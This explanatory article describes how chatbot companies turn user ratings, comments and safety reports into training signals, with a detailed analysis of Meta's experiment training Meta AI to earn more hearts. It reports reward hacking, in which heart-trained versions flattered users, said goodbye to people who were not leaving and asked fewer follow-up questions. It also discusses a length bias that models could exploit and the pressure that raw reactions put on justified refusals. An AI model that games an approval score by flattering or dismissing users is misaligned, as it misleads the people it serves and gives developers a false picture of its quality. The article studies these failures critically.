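# User feedback in consumer chatbots: how ratings, flags and corrections change the model

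## How a reaction in the chat window reaches the model

User feedback is anything people do in response to a chatbot's answer that the company can record and learn from. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Meta AI all run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever comes before. All four let users react to an answer with a tap or two. The companies use some of these reactions to train the next version of the model, to choose between versions, or to find faults. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, stay fixed while people chat with it, so a reaction can only affect a later version.

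### Kinds of feedback

Research commonly distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why feedback to conversational systems breaks down, describes explicit feedback as ratings or corrections, and implicit feedback as something a system derives from behaviour, such as clicks, skips and time spent. A woman who asks for a pancake recipe, gets one without flour and taps the thumbs-down has given explicit feedback, because she meant to judge the answer. If she instead asks for a new recipe without commenting on the old one, her feedback is implicit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an account by Meta engineers, lists other behaviour that a company might treat as implicit feedback: whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. Such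 signals take no extra effort from the user, but they are hard to interpret. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or may have given up.

A typed correction is feedback written in the conversation, such as "no, I meant the other file". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in two collections of chat logs, partly because asking people for ratings can disrupt what they are doing. The model can use a typed correction to fix its answer on the next turn, whereas a thumbs-down goes to the company and doesn't change the conversation.

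Users file a safety report to tell the company that an answer is dangerous or unlawful. A parent might send one after finding that a chatbot has given a teenager a starvation diet. OpenAI instructs ChatGPT users to tap the thumbs-down, as they would for an ordinary complaint, then select an issue and choose "Safety or Legal concern". According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated systems and a trained team then review such reports.

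Papers use these terms differently. Han and colleagues call a heart emoji on an answer "implicit", and Liu and colleagues use the same word for typed corrections. Under the definitions above, a heart is explicit feedback because the user gives it as a verdict, and typed corrections are a separate category.

### From a thumbs-down to a change in the model

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for its opinion of his business plan. The chatbot points out that he has forgotten to budget for rent, and he taps the thumbs-down. The company can tell from the tap that he disliked the answer, but not whether the answer was wrong, rude or merely unwelcome.

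The company logs the rating together with the conversation, since a rating is useless without the response it rates. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before anyone uses it, and may train models on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the whole conversation behind a rating even when the user has opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that if a user has turned off the setting that saves activity but still sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with it.

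Filtering comes next. OpenAI says that it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. Misleading ratings are harder to filter out. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a proper one, so a model trained on raw reactions learns that refusing is bad. They tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety score to counter the bias against refusals.

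Each reaction that is kept becomes a labelled example: the conversation so far, the user's latest message, the answer, and a number, 1 for a positive reaction and 0 for a negative one. The meaning of 0 depends on which answers the engineers include. A dataset of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contains only answers that users rated, so 0 means a thumbs-down. In Meta's dataset of hearts, every sampled answer without a heart gets a 0, whether the user disliked the answer, was indifferent to it or hadn't noticed the feature.

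From many such examples the company trains a reward model, a model that predicts how people would judge an answer. Meta started from a small version of its own language model and replaced the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a single score. The score becomes a probability through this formula:

$$P(\text{like} \mid c, a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(c,a)}}$$

Here *c* is the conversation, *a* is the answer and *s* is the raw score. The higher the score, the closer the predicted chance of a like is to 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The reward model is a binary classifier, and training penalises it for confident mistakes. If the user liked the answer, the penalty is −ln *P*; if not, it is −ln(1 − *P*). A reward model that gave the remark about rent an 88% chance of a like incurs a penalty of 2.13 when the user gives it a thumbs-down.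 Had it predicted 12%, the penalty would have been 0.13. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty across all the examples, so this one thumbs-down has only a very small effect on the model's general estimate of which answers people like. The finished reward model can then score answers that no user has seen.

Feedback can also take the form of a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Paid annotators usually work this way, and ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to do the same. For such data engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

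$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Each answer has a reward *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^*r* for A divided by the sum of e^*r* for both answers. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, these values are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted chance is 73%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, while a gap of 3 gives 95%. Comparisons have an advantage over single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because the same person judges both answers to the same prompt. With single ratings, a cheerful chat about holidays may get more likes than a question about tax whatever the chatbot writes, so a classifier trained on them can end up scoring the topic rather than the quality of the answer.

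The reward model then guides reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard three-stage recipe for the whole procedure, known as RLHF, which goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of questions with good answers. They then train a reward model on people's preferences. In the last stage, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Meta's version drew four answers per prompt, kept the best-scoring one and trained the model towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

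### Several scores, one winner

Companies rarely train on a single score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals are meant to capture, and states that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Meta's engineers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the predicted user reaction.

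The man's business plan shows what such weights can do. Take two possible answers, with invented scores between 0 and 1. The plain answer opens with the missing rent and scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for predicted reaction. The flattering answer praises the plan and mentions rent in its last line; it scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives these totals:

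| Weight on predicted reaction | Plain answer | Flattering answer | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 | plain |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | plain |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | flattering |

The order flips at a weight of 0.175, although neither answer changed and nobody decided that flattery was good. Helpfulness fell from 70% to 54% of the total weight when the third score was added at a weight of 0.3, even though nobody lowered its own weight. The spread of the scores matters as much as the weights. If the predicted reactions were 0.02 and 0.06 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, the plain answer would score higher in every row.

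The sum simplifies what Meta did. Han and colleagues trained on each objective with its own set of prompts, so no single answer received all three scores, and the weights set how strongly each objective influenced the model overall. The objectives still competed with each other, as they do in the sum.

Optimising against a score also risks reward hacking, in which the model raises the score by exploiting a flaw in it, without giving better answers. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long answers, reinforcement learning will magnify that bias. Han and colleagues describe length as particularly easy to exploit in this way, and they checked beforehand that their reward model's scores barely correlated with length. The flaw may also lie in the users' feedback. A more accurate reward model would stop overrating length, but it would still overrate flattery for as long as users do.

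### Other routes

Feedback can change a product without any training. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two model versions and compares how they behave. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The results help decide which version everyone gets, though they don't alter either one. Over a series of releases, this selection can shift the model in the same direction as training would. A reward model can do some of the screening in advance. Han and colleagues scored candidate models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to predict how users would react, and recommended holding back versions that scored worse. They added that the score should be used with other checks because it mostly captures positive tone.

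Staff also read feedback to find failures. OpenAI's Model Quality team may respond to reported content by adding filters that keep ChatGPT from relying on an unreliable source. These filters do not change the model's parameters. At Google, trained teams read user feedback. Reviewers of a subset of chats judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. A rewritten answer can be used in fine-tuning as an example for the model to imitate, which a thumbs-down does not provide.

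Developers can also combine user flags with paid labels. In *Constraining Participation*, a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe how OpenAI trained reward models on answers that users had flagged as non-factual and on additional labelled comparisons. GPT-4 then invented facts less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

The remaining route trains the chatbot directly on likes and dislikes, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier method that also skips the reward model, needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Users mostly rate one answer at a time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so their ratings usually don't provide such pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from single ratings. It compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability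 under a fixed reference copy, then raises that ratio for a liked answer and lowers it for a disliked one. The push on a liked answer fades once the answer has become much more probable than it was under the reference copy. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Developers can accordingly give dislikes more weight than likes, though the default settings in the *Guide* weight them equally.

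A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may carry less information than a comparison, but such ratings are cheaper to collect and far more abundant, and KTO's designers were counting on that volume to make up the difference. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matched or beat DPO on the same preference data, which the researchers had split from pairs into single judgements for KTO. One explanation it offers is that KTO in effect ignores examples that are hard to learn, which protects the model from noise but risks discarding difficult cases that matter.

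### Users and paid annotators

Annotators follow written guidelines and judge the answers the company selects, and the company knows who they are and can check their work. Users have no guidelines and choose which answers to rate and when. Most answers get no rating; on Meta AI, about one message in a thousand receives a heart. Nobody verifies whether a rating comes from an expert, a child, a prankster or someone who hit the wrong button, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. The users who give feedback may also differ from users as a whole, a problem called participation bias. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people does not correct it.

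Unlike annotators, users know what they wanted. Han and colleagues base their case for user feedback on this, arguing that annotators apply rules that researchers wrote, which may not match the priorities of ordinary users. The argument is strongest for tone, format and relevance. It is weaker for facts, because the person asking a question often lacks the knowledge to notice a false answer, while an annotator with time and instructions can look it up.

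### Why a rating is not yet a challenge

A challenge mechanism lets a user dispute an answer or a rule, give a reason, and potentially get a reply or a change. A thumbs-down records only the objection. It includes no reason, nobody has to reply to it, and the user gets no remedy and does not learn whether anyone agreed.

Users can explain a reaction in a written comment, but they rarely get a reply. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users, 152 of whom had submitted comments through the interface. Only 11.2% of those 152 reported follow-up from OpenAI, though most who did were satisfied with it. The sample consisted of early adopters and does not represent all ChatGPT users. Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that users cannot revise feedback after sending it, even if they learn something new.

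Safety reports come closer to a challenge because they ask the company to act. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form for such reports by sending 20 from one account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one had received a reply after two weeks, and that reply did not identify the report it answered or offer a next step. The test was small, and the lack of replies does not prove that nobody read the reports.

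OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes an appeals process for users whose accounts or content the company has restricted. These users may receive reasons and can appeal with further information, and OpenAI reverses the restriction if the appeal succeeds. The process does not cover disputes about what ChatGPT tells a user. Google allows a narrow set of challenges to Gemini's answers. Where privacy laws such as the European Union's give people the right, they can use a form or a menu below the answer to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data about them.

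## ChatGPT's feedback buttons: what they ask and who answers

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, it asked people to report harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. It also ran a competition until the end of December in which entrants described risks in their own words on an online form. Winners received $500 in credit for OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models.

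Cooper and Zafiroglu recorded the feedback controls in ChatGPT's chat window in May 2023. Users could tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and either one opened a comment box with checkboxes modelled on "helpful, honest, and harmless", a well-known formula for good AI behaviour. Users who asked for a second answer could say whether it was better than the first, worse or the same. A year later, a thumbs-down opened a list of ready-made complaints instead of the comment box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers for the user to choose between. Claude and Gemini had similar buttons.

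The question about a second answer yields the comparisons needed to fit the Bradley–Terry model. But people often ask for a second answer because the first disappointed them, so the comparisons probably over-represent prompts that ChatGPT handled badly. Preset complaints are easy to count, but they leave out the detail a user would have written.

### What 526 users reported

Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to OpenAI's records, so they ran a survey to find out who uses these buttons, how and why. They advertised it on their social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI developers (including OpenAI's) and on a Discord server for ChatGPT users. To reach people outside the field, they also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. There they invited only people who said in a screening survey that they used chatbots and had submitted feedback.

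Of the 526 respondents in the final sample, more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63.1% were men. Most lived in Europe, with 4.5% in North America and 1.8% in Asia. About a fifth worked or had worked in AI or data science.

Not all of them had given feedback, though 84.2% had. That figure says nothing about how common feedback is among ChatGPT users, because the researchers had gone looking for people who gave it. The survey is more useful on how such people go about it:

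| Kind of feedback | Respondents who had given it | Of those, gave it at least about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Judgement of a second answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

For thumbs and comments, "half the time" means half the times a person used ChatGPT, but for second answers it means half the times they asked for one.

Comments are rarer than ratings partly because of the layout. The comment box opened only after a user clicked a thumb, so people who never rated never saw it. Among the 400 who had used the thumbs, 38% had written a comment. Comments also take more effort. *Feedback by Design* cites workplace research finding that people give detailed feedback only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the time, thought and social awkwardness involved. ChatGPT users had little reason to expect a benefit. When Cooper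 and Zafiroglu asked the 152 commenters whether OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing, 47.4% neither agreed nor disagreed, and the rest split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing.

The researchers also asked commenters why they had written their latest comment, and gave extra weight to each person's main motive. Contributing to AI development scored highest, with 159 points, followed by remarks about personal use of ChatGPT, with 94. Technical faults scored 74 and ideas for new features 73. Social or ethical concerns scored lowest, with 32. OpenAI had asked the public to report harms, but these users mostly saw themselves as helping to improve a product.

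### One person at a time

Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this pattern to the interface, which they analyse in terms of its affordances, the actions it makes easy, difficult or impossible for a particular person. ChatGPT's design encourages quick, frequent, individual judgements of how well the model performed, and discourages discussion among users and feedback from groups.

If ten teachers at a school notice that ChatGPT explains fractions in a way that confuses their pupils, each can tap the thumbs-down, but none can see that the others did the same. They also have no button for a joint complaint that describes the problem and proposes a better explanation. OpenAI receives ten separate ratings, perhaps months apart. People who don't use ChatGPT have even less say, because the buttons appear only after someone has sent a prompt. If ChatGPT tells other people falsehoods about a man, he has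 no button to tap unless he starts a conversation himself.

About a fifth of respondents had shared feedback outside the chat window, most often on X, while only ten had contacted OpenAI directly. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not determine whether discussions on such platforms reach the model's developers.

I find the description of the buttons convincing, but the survey can't show that the buttons caused people to care about performance. Everyone surveyed had used much the same interface, so there was no comparison group. Users could also complain about ethics in the comment box, and one of its checkboxes concerned harm. Perhaps most people who ask for help with an essay care most about whether the help is good. Recruiting on developer forums may also have added to the emphasis on technical faults. Performance and ethics overlap too, since an invented accusation against a real person is both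 a factual error and a social harm.

### What a tap allows OpenAI to do

OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which doesn't delete their saved chats. The opt-out covers new conversations, except those the user rates.

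Suppose a woman who has turned off the training setting spends an hour asking ChatGPT about a lump in her breast. She gives one reassuring answer a thumbs-up, perhaps only to say thank you, and this allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. The rule for consumers has no cut-off, but OpenAI words its rule for programmers more narrowly. It says the thumbs-down button in the Playground, a test page for its API, shares the conversation "up to that point". That button appears only if the programmer's organisation has enabled it.

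This exception also affects what OpenAI can learn from people who have opted out. The company may train on few of their conversations other than the ones they rated, and people may rate mainly when an answer delights or annoys them, which would leave out their ordinary, adequate conversations.

OpenAI does not use temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, to improve its models, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. *Data controls in ChatGPT* does not explain whether rating a temporary chat changes this. By default, OpenAI also does not train on conversations in ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, so an accountant's questions may reach the training data if she asks them through a free account at home, but not through her employer's account.

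OpenAI says authorised staff may also look at a user's content to improve the model, unless the user has opted out. Opting out does not prevent access for other reasons, such as legal matters. The company logs this access and trains the staff in security and privacy.

OpenAI's two help pages on training give no storage period for rated conversations, whereas Anthropic sets a limit of five years.

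### Ratings and safety reports

Users can start a safety report in ChatGPT with the same thumbs-down button they use to rate a response. If a father taps it under a response that contains a starvation diet, then closes the list of complaints, he has sent only a rating.

Companies use ratings in bulk, whereas a safety report concerns one answer that a person can read and check. A hundred thousand ratings can show that users find the answers slightly too long, which no reviewer would discover from a single complaint. But if ChatGPT gives one user in a million a lethal dose for a common medicine, that user's thumbs-down will be lost among the other ratings. A reviewer who reads a safety report about the answer could act on it the same day.

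A company therefore can't rely on ratings to find rare dangers, no matter how many ratings it collects. It also can't treat a fall in thumbs-down ratings as proof that the model has become safer, because a user who believes dangerous advice may well give it a thumbs-up.

Reporting through the thumbs-down may also reduce the user's privacy. OpenAI says that feedback opens the entire conversation to training, and it states no exception for safety reports. If this rule is read literally, a father who has opted out of training and then reports the diet through the button also gives OpenAI permission to train on the conversation.

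### How often people rate, and what they choose

The survey respondents said they rated answers often, but memory is unreliable, and one use of ChatGPT can include dozens of answers. OpenAI's records are better evidence. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed them in *How People Use ChatGPT*, using automated classifiers so that no researcher read the messages.

The researchers don't report how often people rate answers, but the rate can be roughly estimated from their data. In a sample of one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025, they found about 60,000 answers that a user had rated and then followed with another message. That implies about 600 million such answers across all conversations. Users sent 451 million messages a day at the start of this period and 2.6 billion at the end. They would have rated about one answer in 275 if the starting volume had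 held all year, or one in 1,600 at the final volume. The rate Meta reports for hearts, one in a thousand, falls within that range. The true rate for ChatGPT could be higher, because the count leaves out ratings on the last answer of a conversation and the researchers may have drawn on records that were already a sample.

Of those ratings, 86% were thumbs-up. A reward model that predicted a thumbs-up for every answer would be right 86% of the time without having learned anything about quality, so engineers need to check how well a model predicts thumbs-down ratings. The share of thumbs-up among all ratings may be lower than 86%, because the sample excludes users who tap thumbs-down and leave in frustration without sending another message.

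Chatterji and colleagues compared the ratings with implicit feedback by having a language model classify each user's next message as satisfied, dissatisfied or unclear. After a thumbs-up, a satisfied message was 9.5 times as likely as a dissatisfied one. After a thumbs-down, the two were about equally likely. Either many people recover quickly from a bad answer or the classifier misses their annoyance. The second explanation is plausible, since even human annotators agreed little on this task. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators scored 0.20, and the classifier scored 0.14 against the annotators' most common verdict.

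With that caution, the classifier's results support the worry that a reward model may learn to score topics. Messages about feelings, relationships and small talk had more than seven satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for requests involving images and other media.

### Who gives the ratings

Participation bias is difficult to measure because it requires data on both the people who rate and those who don't. Young men predominate among the raters in the survey, but they also did among ChatGPT's early users. Chatterji and colleagues classified users' first names and found that, excluding names they could not classify, about 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine names, which is higher than the survey's 63.1% share of men. By June 2025 the share of users with masculine names had fallen to 48%, so a survey of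 raters today might find far more women even if men and women had always been equally willing to rate.

In the survey, 42.4% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of adult messages. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of messages, but they don't suggest that young people are especially keen to rate responses.

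Cooper and Zafiroglu also ran 40 statistical tests for differences within their sample. They corrected for the number of tests, since 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives even if nothing were related. They found no significant link between age or gender and having used the thumbs. Frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to have used them, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both links were weak, while the link between region and writing comments was somewhat stronger.

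These results suggest that familiarity with the product matters more than age or gender. However, participants were recruited partly for having given feedback, so the sample is weak evidence of how people who give feedback differ from people who don't. Heavy users also have more answers to rate, which gives them more influence even if they are no more willing to rate each one.

Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given no feedback, 27 hadn't known that they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought that feedback would change nothing. A company that counted missing ratings as either approval or disapproval would misread most of these people.

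ChatGPT's users have changed a lot since the survey. In the spring of 2023, only about 15% of American adults had tried it. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users worldwide, with especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The survey's respondents were early adopters whom Prolific had filtered for fluent English, so they don't represent this population.

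OpenAI could say much more about who rates ChatGPT's responses. Its researchers had users' ages, countries and first names, aggregated data on the occupations of some of them, and a large sample of ratings. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes the users and reports the split between thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but does not break the ratings down by who gave them. Cooper and Zafiroglu had already noted in 2024 that neither the number nor the characteristics of people who submit feedback were freely available. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether a nurse's objection to a medical answer is as likely to reach OpenAI as a programmer's objection to code.

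## Meta AI: training a chatbot to receive more hearts

Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to an answer by holding a finger on it. In 2025 Han and colleagues described how Meta trained the chatbot to receive more hearts. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, used it to train two new versions, and tested both on the public. One version received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without the heart score, and the other received 28% more. Both also wrote "bye" more often, sometimes to people who showed no sign of leaving.

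### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to collect at scale, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that such choices often begin with "vibes", so they checked the link using data on new users. They counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using Meta AI. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how a factor relates to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether retention was related to the share of answers that drew each reaction on a user's first day. The analysis adjusted for factors such as how many prompts the user sent and how often they asked for images.

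| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for a 10-point rise in its share | Retention, if it would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

The last column uses an invented starting point of 30% retention to show what the ratios mean. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 30% retention means odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by a ratio of 1.08 gives 0.46, or 31.6% retention.

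Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, and Meta chose them. The link for thumbs-downs was almost as strong in the other direction (1/0.93 = 1.075). Thumbs-downs would also have provided examples of answers that users disliked, which hearts don't.

A 10-percentage-point rise is very large for such a rare reaction. It takes a user from no hearts to one heart in every ten answers, while the average on Meta AI is about one in a thousand.

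### Teaching a model to predict them

Hearts are hard to learn from because they are so rare. A random sample of a million answers would include only about 1,000, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%. Unless they repeated some examples, they needed roughly 100 million answers to find 100,000 hearts. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

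The model overestimates the chance of a heart because hearts were overrepresented in its training data. The odds of a heart were 1 to 9 in that data but are about 1 to 999 among real users, which is 111 times lower. An answer that the model gives a 50% chance of a heart therefore has a real chance of about 0.9%. The answers still rank in the same order, and the chatbot's training depends on that ranking.

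The reward model had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. This means that, given a random answer with a heart and a random answer without one, the model scores the answer with the heart higher 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two answers usually come from different conversations, so the model may succeed partly by scoring the topic. To be useful for training a chatbot, the model has to rank different replies to the same message.

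Han and colleagues tested whether single ratings can teach this skill. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs with the usual method. The result is encouraging, but the test avoided a problem that hearts pose. Users mostly give hearts to companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the topic is a strong clue to the label. The test data had no such clue, because random deletion left every prompt equally likely to keep its preferred or rejected answer.

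The better evidence comes from ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. The reward model's average score for each version on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. With only ten versions, a standard calculation puts the 95% interval at about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, and a score that predicts behaviour well can stop doing so once developers train a chatbot to raise it.

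### Three versions of Meta AI

For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
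| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's predictions remained fairly accurate even after training had targeted them. The model scored the moderate version 18% higher than the baseline and the aggressive version 33% higher. Both figures exceed the real increases but fall within the study's margins of error.

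The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The average length of answers changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth is a large part of what people want.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences unchanged but shrink the 16% to about 2%. The baseline's average score is 0.25 higher than the aggressive version's. Under the model, a baseline answer with the average score has a 56% chance of being more helpful than an average-scoring answer from the aggressive version, and a 52% chance against one from the moderate version.

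The aggressive version was somewhat less helpful, and the loss affected far more answers than the 28% gain in hearts, which amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version as a healthy balance, but they don't say whether Meta adopted it. In their introduction, they write that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit their figures for the aggressive version.

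### "Bye! Sending love!"

Some conversations with the aggressive version went badly wrong. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and when the user typed more gibberish, it said goodbye again and wished them a good rest of the day. Another user who wrote only "ok" got a similar farewell.

People often tap the heart on the last message of a pleasant chat to close the conversation. The heart may be for the whole exchange, but the dataset attaches it to the farewell. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly. If one of the chatbot's four attempts at a training prompt was a farewell, it had an advantage even when the user wanted to continue. Over about 10,000 rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often.

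Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending, and a question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps it going. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. A reply with a higher heart score also asked whether the user wanted to talk, but ended by offering a list of resources.

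Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but one of the sample answers they use to compare the moderate version with the baseline shows the same fault. When a user greets the chatbot, the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The moderate version didn't repeat itself as the aggressive one did, but its use of "bye" almost tripled.

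The word "bye" explains little of the rise in hearts. Its share of answers grew by about two percentage points in the aggressive version. If each of those answers became twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Other farewells may have contributed, since the count covers only answers containing "bye", but most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. Filtering out every "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious change but leave most of the training's effect.

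Han and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which they did not test. Meta could count the heart score only for answers that are already helpful enough, instead of adding it to the helpfulness score. A farewell in reply to a greeting would fail the helpfulness test, so its high heart score would not count, while a farewell in reply to "good night" would pass. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reports that reward models built on user signals proved unsuitable for direct training, partly because thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations.

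### How certain are the gains?

With a million prompts in each group, the baseline's rate of 0.100% means 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version's 0.128% means 1,280. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, Han and colleagues divided it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two equally good versions. The pooled rate across both groups, *p*, is 0.114%, and *N* is a million:

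$$z = \frac{0.00128 - 0.00100}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\times\frac{2}{N}}} = \frac{0.000280}{0.0000477} \approx 5.9$$

A difference 5.9 times its standard error would occur by chance about four times in a billion. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 19% to 37%.

The moderate version's result is much weaker. That version received about 97 more hearts than the baseline, and *z* is 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, an increase of 0.7% to 18.7%. Chance would produce a difference this large about 3.4% of the time.

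Even these figures are calculated as if every prompt were independent. But Meta randomly assigned users, and one user sends many prompts. A user who likes giving hearts may give several, so a few such users in one group can look like widespread approval.

Researchers at Facebook and other technology companies had described this problem years earlier. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) compared groups of Facebook users who had received identical treatment. In two weeks of search data, a test that treated every observation as independent found a "significant" difference nearly half the time, rather than the expected 5%.

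Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which every user contributes the same number of observations, *m*. Dependence multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *ρ* measures how similar one user's observations are, from 0 (no more similar than those of different users) to 1 (identical). The moderate version's result stops being significant if the variance grows by just 17%. If each user sent 20 prompts, a *ρ* of 0.009 would be enough to cause that growth. A user who gave one heart would need to give hearts to only about 1% of the other answers they received. That seems quite likely, since anyone who gives a heart has found the feature and chosen to use it.

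The aggressive version's result is much more robust. Assuming 20 prompts per user, it would lose significance only if people who gave one heart also gave hearts to about 42% of their other answers. These figures are approximate because users differ in how much they write, but they suggest that the 28% increase is real and that the 9.7% increase may not be. Meta could have resolved the uncertainty by calculating the margin of error from users rather than prompts, as Deng and colleagues recommend.

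### Facts and refusals

The reward model distinguished true answers from false ones poorly, because users can reward only what seems true to them. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

It also gave justified refusals lower scores, and Meta relied on the safety score to offset this. The moderate version had more safety violations and fewer wrongful refusals than the baseline, as one would expect if the safety score offset the effect only in part. The aggressive version put three times the weight on hearts but had no more violations, which makes the pattern less clear. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The violation rates also come from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see one.

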